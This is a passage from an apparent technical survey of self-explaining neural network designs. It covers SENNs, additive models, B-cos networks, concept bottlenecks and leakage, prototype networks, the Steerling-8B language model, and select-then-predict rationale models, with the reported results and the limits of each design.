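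Lobet and Chiaromonte show that an exact sum can also be meaningless. Their design, PiNets, multiplies learned coefficients by features the user chooses, such as pixels. They trained several versions to detect triangles in pictures of simple shapes. One version produced its map of coefficients with a plain layer that ignored the layout of the image. It classified the pictures accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions that built up the map in stages, keeping neighbouring positions together, located the triangles far better. All the versions computed their predictions from their maps in much the same way, so the difference came from how they produced the coefficients.

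Lobet and Chiaromonte also object that a SENN with learned concepts combines the outputs of two black boxes, the concept encoder and the network that sets the weights. An ordinary classifier also ends in a weighted sum of learned features, but its weights are fixed, so it has only one black box. The objection is serious for images but weaker for a loan application, where the features need no encoder.

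### The 2018 experiments

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network reached 99.11% accuracy without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. That drop of less than half a percentage point is small, but MNIST is an easy task on which almost any reasonable network does well.

They also trained a network to predict defendants' COMPAS scores. It reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression, which has fixed weights. This shows the benefit of letting the weights vary. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by making the network explainable would require a comparison with an unrestricted network. Moderate penalties sometimes improved accuracy, probably because they discourage the network from fitting noise.

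Their faithfulness test removes each feature by setting its coefficient to zero, then compares the weights with the resulting drops in probability. This avoids the usual problems with baselines because the network never receives an altered input, but it also makes the test much easier to pass. Zeroing a coefficient must change the logit by exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), so the test mainly checks that the network adds its terms correctly. In the loan example, it would confirm that debt contributes −0.6 but miss the change in the income weight that kept the applicant from getting the loan.

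The stability test was more demanding. For each input, the researchers searched nearby for the altered version that changed the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

For methods that explain raw inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, the stability comparison used their attributions in place of θ and the inputs in place of h. The self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable than all the post-hoc methods. In one demonstration, adding faint noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

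The researchers could follow gradients to find the worst case for their own network, but they had to search by trial and error for the other methods, with only 40 tries per input for LIME. This less thorough search probably made the post-hoc methods look more stable than they were, which strengthens the result. However, the penalty trains the network for stability, which is different from faithfulness, since an explanation that never changed would get a perfect stability score even if it were wrong.

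### Changing the concepts without changing the answer

Another weakness of the stability score is that it divides by the change in the concepts, so a network can score well even if a tiny alteration to the image changes its concepts completely. To exploit this, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST. They then searched for alterations to test images, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that brought the concept values close to those of a different digit without changing the predicted label.

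In one case the network still classified a 9 as a 9, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than an unaltered image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The weights hardly changed. The penalty limits how much the weights change when the concept values change, but nothing limits how much the concept values change when the image does. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding such a limit, or training the network on images altered in this way.

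Their images came from a deliberate search, so we can't tell from the result how often ordinary noise would have the same effect. Still, two images that look alike and get the same diagnosis can come with different explanations, which matters to a doctor reading a scan. The attack doesn't apply when h(x) = x, because the "concepts" are then the inputs themselves.

### A network that assigns phones to base stations

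Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), researchers at Ericsson, used that simpler approach in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*. Their network determines when a phone should connect to a base station or disconnect from it. Its inputs are 13 measurements, including signal strength and the load on each station, and it learns by trial and error from a reward for connection quality. Engineers already understand these measurements, so they serve as the concepts.

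In a simulation with three phones and three stations, the self-explaining network achieved an average return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network of similar size and 1.428 for the best rule of thumb. Returns varied by 0.2 or more between runs, so the two networks performed about equally well. The researchers found that returns fell as they strengthened the penalty, and they could not recommend one value of λ for every problem.

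To check the explanations, Nowosadko and colleagues averaged them over many decisions and compared the results with three post-hoc methods. The averaged explanations agreed strongly with DeepLift and InputXGradient, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP. The agreement with InputXGradient is weaker evidence, because that method multiplies each input by its gradient, and the penalty trains the gradients to match the weights, so its scores should be close to θᵢ(x)xᵢ anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the network that sets the weights remains opaque.

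### Giving each feature its own network

Three other designs also produce exact sums. Neural additive models eliminate the gap in the loan example, while BagNets eliminate it only between distant parts of an image. B-cos networks do not remove the gap, but their weights are easier to read.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give every feature a small network of its own, which sees no other feature:

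f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The small networks are trained together. Each can be as opaque inside as any other network, but a graph can show its whole function because it has only one input and one output. The graphs of every fᵢ together describe the model exactly, and they often fit on a single page. On credit data, for instance, they show that a longer credit history raises an applicant's score.

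In a loan model of this kind, an income of 2 contributes 1.6 regardless of how much the applicant owes, and paying off the debt changes only the debt term. If a debt of zero contributes nothing, the logit rises to 1.0 and the applicant gets the loan, as one would predict from the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues shift each graph so that it averages zero over the training data and move the difference into β. Setting a term to zero therefore replaces it with its average, and the graph shows the effect of any other value.

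The graph of a feature's effect on the output sometimes has sharp jumps. In California, for example, predicted house prices jump at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Ordinary networks tend to smooth out these jumps. The researchers therefore also tried hidden units that multiply the input by e^w instead of w, so that a small change in w can produce a very steep slope.

Because the model is additive, it can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, show this with artificial data where the outcome follows a wave as one feature rises, and a second feature turns the wave upside down. The additive model fitted a nearly straight line, because the two waves cancel on average. On real data, the effect of this limitation on performance varies. The table gives some of their results, including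 those for their own model, neural additive experts.

| Model | House prices (error, lower is better) | Deaths in intensive care (AUC, higher is better) | Income (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.910 |
| Neural additive experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.927 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.928 |

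AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and 1 is perfect. On the intensive-care data, the additive model does as well as the ordinary network. On house prices, its error is 14% higher, presumably because the effect of one feature on the price, such as the number of rooms, depends on others, such as the location.

Neural additive experts recover that accuracy by letting each feature's contribution depend on the other features, within limits. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, and a gate that takes all the features as input determines how to mix their outputs. The contribution always lies between the lowest and highest expert output for that feature's value. If the experts for an income of 2 ranged from 1.0 to 1.6, the lender could report this range along with the contribution. The applicant would then know that income might contribute 0.6 less if another feature changed,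 which is enough to cancel the benefit of paying off the debt. Penalizing disagreement between experts narrows the ranges, and in the limit the model becomes purely additive.

Interactions also make it harder to prove that an explanation is sufficient. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how to find the smallest set of features that is provably sufficient for a prediction. In a purely additive network, an algorithm can find this set with a number of formal checks that grows linearly with the size of the problem. They prove that when terms can involve several features, even with a fixed limit on how many, the task is as hard as it is for networks in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial number of checks is then enough in the worst case.

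The problem becomes manageable again if features interact only within small, separate groups. Refaeli and colleagues used a model of this kind on a home-loan dataset and found sets containing 21% of the features on average, while a standard method that discards features one at a time needed 55%. The proofs covered only changes of up to 0.1 in the other features, so they would not cover an applicant who pays off an entire debt.

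Additivity doesn't guarantee stability either, since a graph with a sharp jump gives two similar applicants very different contributions. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2026) compared both designs at predicting the time until an event such as death. The SENN gave more stable and consistent explanations than the additive model, but the additive model handled uninformative features better. A hybrid that combined separate networks for the features with the SENN penalty was the most robust to uninformative features.

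### Adding up evidence from small patches

One network per feature makes little sense for photographs, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, use patches instead. Their BagNet modifies a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, by shrinking many of its filters to a single pixel, so that each unit in the last layer depends on only a small square of the image. They tested squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The network computes a list of features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each class. A class's logit is the average of its evidence over all patches, and the map of that evidence is the explanation.

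The evidence from a patch can't depend on anything outside it. If someone alters several parts of an image, and the parts lie further apart than the width of a patch, the total change in the logit is exactly the sum of the changes that each alteration would cause alone:

f(x) − f(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = [f(x) − f(x + δ₁)] + [f(x) − f(x + δ₂)]

The loan applicant lacked this guarantee. It fails at shorter distances because the patches overlap and a deep network processes each one. Covering part of a wheel can change the evidence from every patch that overlaps the covered area, so the map shows which small region mattered but not how its pixels combined.

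The restriction also produces odd decisions. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle would, because it ignores how the parts fit together. The maps make such habits easy to spot, such as the network recognising the tench, a large fish, partly from fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera. Even so, BagNets came fairly close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which suggests that small local details are enough for much of that task.

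### Weights that line up with the input

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the basic operation inside the network. A B-cos unit scales its weight vector w to length 1, giving ŵ, and multiplies the usual weighted sum of its input x by a factor that depends on the angle between x and ŵ:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

When B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output shrinks sharply unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. A unit's output can be at most the length of its input, and it reaches that maximum only when the input and weights line up perfectly. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that are typical of the class.

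For a given input, the factor is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Each input feature's contribution is its value times its entry in W(x). Unlike a SENN, the network doesn't need a separate network to set the weights. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), who adapted the method to language models in *B-cos LM*, explain that the constants layers usually add must be removed, because otherwise part of the output would belong to no feature.

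Black pixels have a value of zero, so they can't contribute to W(x)x. Böhle and colleagues therefore store each colour value r together with 1 − r, which lets dark areas count as evidence too. Black pixels also need special treatment in removal tests with a baseline of zero.

These networks stand out for their readable weights rather than for the exact sum. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), who extended the approach to networks that work on graphs such as molecules in *B-cos GNNs*, note that ordinary networks with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, can be rewritten in a similar way, but their weights generally don't resemble anything a person would recognise. *B-cosification* (2024) shows the same difference by converting trained networks to the B-cos form without at first changing what they compute. The explanations are hard to interpret at that stage and become readable only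 after further training with B above 1. In Böhle and colleagues' image networks, the rows of W(x) look like coloured pictures of the object, though most architectures lose a little accuracy.

The weights may be readable, but they still depend on the whole input, so a feature that contributes 0 can still affect the output. Take a single unit with B = 2, x = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, which gives an output of 1.8. The first feature contributes all 1.8 and the second contributes 0. Removing the second feature changes the input to (3, 0), which lines up perfectly with the weights, so the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 3.

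*SIC* (2025), which defends the faithfulness of B-cos explanations, explicitly treats W(x) as fixed when explaining a particular input, while acknowledging that the matrix varies between inputs. The explanation therefore describes exactly how the network multiplied and added for that input. It can't predict what the network will do after a feature is removed, so finding that out requires running the network again.

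## Building a network that decides through named concepts or prototypes

The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola can learn their own concepts, but the reader then has to guess from example images what each concept means. Concept bottleneck models instead learn concepts that people have named in advance, such as "bone spurs". Prototype networks use no names and show a piece of a training image that the network treats as similar to part of the input. The step from concepts or prototypes to the answer is usually easy to follow. The main doubts are whether a concept carries only the information its name describes and whether the prototype image shows what the network matched.

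### Predicting the concepts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. A concept predictor g turns the input x into a short list of concept values, and a label predictor f computes the answer using only those values, so the output is f(g(x)). One of the paper's tasks was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists also use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

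Every training example needs the right concept values as well as the right answer, and this gives two losses. The task loss L_Y measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss L_C adds up the errors in the concepts. Joint training minimises

L_Y + λL_C

With λ near zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle layer can contain anything. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately. In their sequential version, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept values and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use.

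Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label predictor computes

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

and that the concept predictor gives one X-ray a value of 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs. The grade is 2.3. A radiologist who recognises the "spur" as a flaw in the image can set spurs to 0, and the model then outputs 1.8. She can also take this as a counterfactual explanation: if the model had not found a spur, it would have given a grade of 1.8.

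That answer is exact, unlike the one in the loan example, where paying off a debt also changed the weight on income. The label predictor is fixed and depends only on the concept values, so rerunning it with a changed value shows how the model responds, even if f is a small network instead of a sum. But the answer describes the model's account of the X-ray, not the knee itself. If the spur really were absent, the concept predictor might also give the joint space a different value. Koh and colleagues add that a concept need not cause the outcome. Swelling may predict arthritis well, so correcting its value can make the predicted grade more accurate, even if changing the swelling itself would have no effect on the disease.

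On the X-rays, the joint model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the images, the ordinary network 17.5% and the independent version 24%. When the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and then swapped the backgrounds between species for the test, the bottleneck model misclassified 48% of the images and the ordinary network 63%. The bottleneck model probably did better because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept is less closely tied to any one background.

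On the X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts also cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from people working with the model. For the birds, the researchers had also cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. They acknowledge that this makes the bird results optimistic.

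One X-ray model became slightly worse at predicting the grade when the researchers corrected its concept values. They had trained it jointly with λ = 0.01, which weighted accuracy on the grade far more heavily than accuracy on the concepts. As a result, its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named for, and the label predictor had come to rely on those mismatched values.

### When a concept carries more than its name

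Concept leakage means that a concept variable carries information its name does not describe. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates it with handwritten digits, where a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". If the concepts are yes-or-no values, they determine the answer only for fours and fives. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, so if all digits are equally common, the model can't be right more than 60% of the time.

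But a concept predictor usually outputs probabilities. It might give a 9 a 10% chance of being a 4, because the two look alike, and give an 8 only a 1% chance. The label predictor can then learn that a value near 10% means "odd". The explanation for the 9 would be that it is probably neither a 4 nor a 5, which is true but isn't why the model answered "odd".

Leakage happens even if the concept predictor finishes training before anyone chooses the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports that this precaution didn't prevent leakage completely, and neither did adding unnamed variables to absorb the remaining information or removing correlations between concepts. Even random concepts leaked information, and adding more of them increased the leakage. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), reducing an image to a few continuous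 numbers always preserves some of the structure in the data, and a label predictor can use that structure whatever the numbers are called.

To measure leakage, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares the soft concept values ĉ, which are probabilities, with the hard yes-or-no values c. Leakage is the information that ĉ adds about the answer y when c is already known:

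I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit example, the hard values leave 0.8 bits on average, because eight digits in ten still have two equally likely identities. If the soft values identify every digit, the uncertainty falls to zero and the leakage is 0.8 bits.

Such quantities are difficult to estimate for long lists of continuous numbers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. A linear classifier then predicts the answer from the least relevant concepts, once with their true values and once with the model's values. If the classifier does much better with the model's values, those values must carry information beyond the concepts themselves. The leakage score averages this gap as the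 classifier receives more concepts.

The simplest remedy is to pass only hard values to the label predictor. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduces a stricter design, SupCBM, which has no trained label predictor. Two classes can differ in score only through concepts that belong to one class and not the other. The model can't tell images of one class from those of another that shares all its concepts. This design stops a label predictor from exploiting faint signals in the probabilities, but the concept predictor may still use the wrong evidence. For instance, it can detect "black wings" accurately from the type of background if the two occur together in the training photographs.

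Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the information gets through some other way. On the bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy as the list of concepts got shorter. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes encouraging benign leakage by training the model to do well when a user has set every concept.

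Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks. This seems too strong. A hard bottleneck with missing concepts makes more mistakes, but the concepts it shows still determine every answer, including the wrong ones. A model with benign leakage may be more accurate and just as easy to correct, yet base an answer on something its explanation leaves out. That may be acceptable to a radiologist who mainly wants a good second opinion, but such an explanation is a poor basis for telling someone why a model refused them a loan.

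### Matching parts of an image to training examples

Labelling concepts takes expert time, and for some tasks nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, which avoids both problems because it needs only ordinary class labels. Its explanations pair a part of the new photograph, such as a bird's head, with a similar part of a training photograph. Rudin, who recommends such networks for images, helped design it.

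A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of numbers. ProtoPNet then compares every cell z with each of its learned prototypes p, which are lists of the same length, and keeps the best match:

similarity = max over cells of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The last layer computes each species' logit as a weighted sum of the similarities. The weights start at 1 for that species' prototypes and −0.5 for all others, so the first match would add 3.954 to the logit for "clay-coloured sparrow" and the second would subtract 0.72.

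Each species has ten prototypes. Training pulls at least one cell of every image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its species, so the network can show a real piece of a photograph for every prototype. Finally, training adjusts the weights of the last layer.

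The similarity scores produce the prediction. But the network computes them by comparing lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a reader comparing the pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this with two experiments.

In the first, they searched for changes to a photograph, too faint to see at no more than 8/255 per pixel, that would make the network match a prototype to an absurd part of the image. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species. Since this takes a deliberate attack, the result gives little indication of how often explanations go wrong in normal use.

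The second experiment is closer to ordinary conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from several sources. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy also fell. The networks had partly learned to recognise compression artefacts, but their explanations pointed to parts of a bird, so a reader could not have noticed the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI or ultrasound images could have the same effect, and implausible matches would be harder to spot there. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

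A match can be hard to interpret even when the network is working as intended. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on such networks and notes that people can't tell from a pair of patches whether the network matched their shape, colour or texture. Some prototypes show mostly background. The survey also describes a test of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The model gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to people.

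*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reduces the ambiguity about what a prototype represents by showing several training patches for each one. If the patches have only a shade of blue in common, the reader can infer that the colour matters. In their experiments, accuracy was comparable to that of networks with one patch per prototype. But the reader still has to work out the concept, and several patches with the same compression artefacts would be as misleading as one.

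### Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck

A language model can write about almost any subject, so its bottleneck would need thousands of concepts, and nobody could label enough text by hand. The company Guide Labs automated the labelling. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

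They first built a library of concepts called Atlas. A language model read 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million short chunks, and wrote descriptive tags for each chunk, producing about 14 million different tags. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to details such as a particular technique in machine learning. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks, with these concepts and a few others for things like tone.

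For each position in a text, Steerling-8B computes a hidden state h, a long list of numbers. An ordinary language model would turn h directly into logits for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, with weights between 0 and 1 that depend on how strongly the model detects each concept. The second, û, is a similar sum for about 100,000 "unknown" concepts that the model learned without names. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the last layer is linear, the logit for a token y splits in the same way, where W_y is the list of output weights for that token:

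ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. In a report on a football match, for example, the logit for "he" might be 4.0, with 2.0 from "sports", 0.5 from other named concepts, 1.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual (again with invented numbers).

Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. One trains named concepts to match the labels from Atlas, one trains unknown concepts to account for what the named ones miss, and one discourages overlap between the two groups. The labels mark only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its values for single tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, two tokens with a value of 0.5 each give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

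Steerling-8B also differs from most language models, which learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones. In its training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the text, and the model learns to fill the gaps, working in blocks of 64 tokens. The model therefore learns to treat the mask as missing information. To find which words in a prompt mattered, the team uses the mask as the baseline for integrated gradients, rather than a zero or blank that never appeared in training.

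### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if it is trained so that its explanations meet five conditions. The first three are about whether the explanations describe the model's computation correctly, and the other two are about whether they mean anything to a person.

| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling-8B |
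|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The design of the network |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Algebra, for changes to a concept's term in the final sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such changes | Masking, and later training with amplified concepts |
| Interpretation | A concept's description matches what its variable encodes | Measurements by people and by a language model |
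| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Measurements of the model's logits |

Agreement requires |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ_y is the actual change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ_y is the change implied by the explanation, and ξ is a tolerance. In the football report, setting the "sports" term to zero lowers the logit for "he" by exactly 2.0, so the condition holds with ξ = 0.

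The three parts add up to h because the residual ε is defined as h minus the concepts. They would do so even if the concept vectors were random, so the sum doesn't show that the concepts play a real role. Editing "sports" changes the output only if ε keeps its old value, since recomputing ε would cancel the edit. Training gives the concepts that role by randomly removing some of ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it.

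The exact sum also covers only the last step of the computation. To steer the model's writing towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in many layers, and later layers process it in ways the sum does not describe. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested did not activate, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The researchers attributed this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, so they included them in a second training stage. The average score for expressing the chosen concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

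The mask makes it reasonable to remove a word from the prompt and observe the result, but integrated gradients may still disagree with that result. In the film review that contains both "awful" and "boring", integrated gradients gives each word half the credit, although removing either one changes nothing. The method also computes gradients at blends of the mask and the real word, but training includes only the mask and the real word themselves. Madsen and colleagues track four interpretability metrics, none of which tests whether the scores for input words predict the effect of masking them.

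### Do the names fit, and how much do they cover?

The team tested the names in Atlas in a two-phase study. In the first phase, nine people looked at lists of words that were unusually common in text labelled with a given concept, and suggested a name for the concept without seeing the existing one. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and noise in 17%.

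In the second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or lower. The Atlas names seem about as good as human ones, or slightly better, although this phase covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts.

The study tested whether a name fits the labelled text, not whether the corresponding variable inside Steerling-8B encodes the same thing. To assess the variable, a language model rated how well each concept's description matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. The labels used in training were also imperfect. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts to new text at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately present".

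Concepts accounted for 87.6% of the prediction after the second training stage and 89.3% after training on instructions. These figures include the unknown concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction the named ones explain. The metric also adds up the absolute values of the contributions. If named concepts add 6 to a logit, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 11/12, or 92%, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

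The measured overlap between named and unknown concepts also rose after instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes it harder to tell which group caused an output.

### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, varying compute over three orders of magnitude. They describe the module's performance penalty as a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with scale. For standard language models, the best achievable loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For masked language models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072.

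Taken literally, these figures mean that the models with concepts improve faster. The researchers attribute this to a handicap in the small models, since the module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model. It makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B, and with the same library it would make up less than 1% of the largest models. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. The results therefore give no sign that the penalty grows with scale, but the small models' handicap makes its exact size difficult to determine.

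Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with about 58% for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap grew after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks and five comparable models averaged about 45%. The other models also differ in their training data and methods, so neither gap can be attributed to the concepts alone. All of them are small and older than Steerling-8B, so these results are little help in judging how it compares with the strongest models of 2026.

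A small-scale test suggests the tradeoff more directly. Removing the residual would make the concepts' share 100% by definition, but the model lost too much capability without it, so the team kept it.

### How an exact sum can mislead

Suppose the "sports" variable in the football report also responds to men's names. Setting its term to zero still lowers the logit for "he" by exactly 2.0, so nativeness and agreement hold. But a reader would conclude that the model wrote "he" because the text was about sport, when it actually did so because of a name. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender, and classify it as a failure of interpretation. An auditor who looked for gender bias only in the named contributions would miss it.

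To guard against this, their training sometimes replaces the model's own concept values with the labeled ones, so that information hidden in the model's values is less useful. During the main run, the replacement rate fell from 100% to 50%. In the second stage it fell to zero, because no labels are available when the model is in use. From then on, mainly the concept loss keeps the variables close to the concepts they are named after. None of the four metrics is a leakage test like those for image models, which compare how well a concept's true value and the model's value predict something the concept should not reveal.

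A large residual also makes an explanation misleading. If the logit of 4.0 for "he" consisted of 0.3 from named concepts, 0.2 from unknown concepts and 3.5 from the residual, the sum would still be exact, but a list of the top named concepts would account for less than a tenth of it. Readers can notice this only if the explanation also shows the contributions of the residual and the unknown concepts.

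## Building a network that first selects the inputs it will use

An explanation made of weighted terms or named concepts can leave out something that affected the output. Select-then-predict networks appear to prevent this. One network, the selector, picks a few features of the input, and another, the predictor, computes the answer from those features alone. The selected features are the explanation. If a lender's selector picks income and unpaid debts from a form with forty entries, the predictor never receives the applicant's postcode.

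### Training the two networks together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early network of this kind for beer reviews. It predicts the star ratings that reviewers gave for appearance, smell and palate. For a beer with five stars for appearance, it should pick a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody marks the right phrases in the training data, so both networks learn from the ratings alone. They minimise

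‖prediction − rating‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise. The first term is the prediction error when the predictor receives only the picked words. The second counts those words, and the third counts the switches between picked and unpicked words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three separate ones cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so training favours short phrases.

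The selector either keeps a word or drops it, and a choice like that can't be improved in small steps, the way networks usually learn. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output probabilities. For each review, they use these to draw a few selections at random, compute the loss for each, and adjust the selector to make selections with lower loss more likely.

The test used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, 96% of the words the network selected were in the marked sentences, compared with 81% for a network that ranked words by attention. The figures were 95% and 88% for smell, and 80% and 65% for palate. These results measure plausibility, because they compare the network's selections with what human readers marked.

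Later designs changed how the selector chooses. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which picks a fixed number k of features and sets the rest to zero. During training, L2X replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a smooth approximation so that gradients can reach the selector. Its designers meant it as a post-hoc tool that learns from the outputs of a finished model. After training, it explains an input in a single pass, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of model runs. Training the same pair of networks on the true labels instead produces a self-explaining model.

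*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. It also adds a third network that stabilizes training without changing the objectives of the selector and predictor.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective behind L2X and INVASE in one form. Training maximises

E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

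Here s is the selection, m(x, s) is the input x with all unselected features masked, and q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct answer y. R(s) grows with the number of selected features. E averages over the training examples and the selector's random choices. L2X uses a hard limit on the number of selected features in place of the penalty λR(s).

### A guarantee with a gap in it

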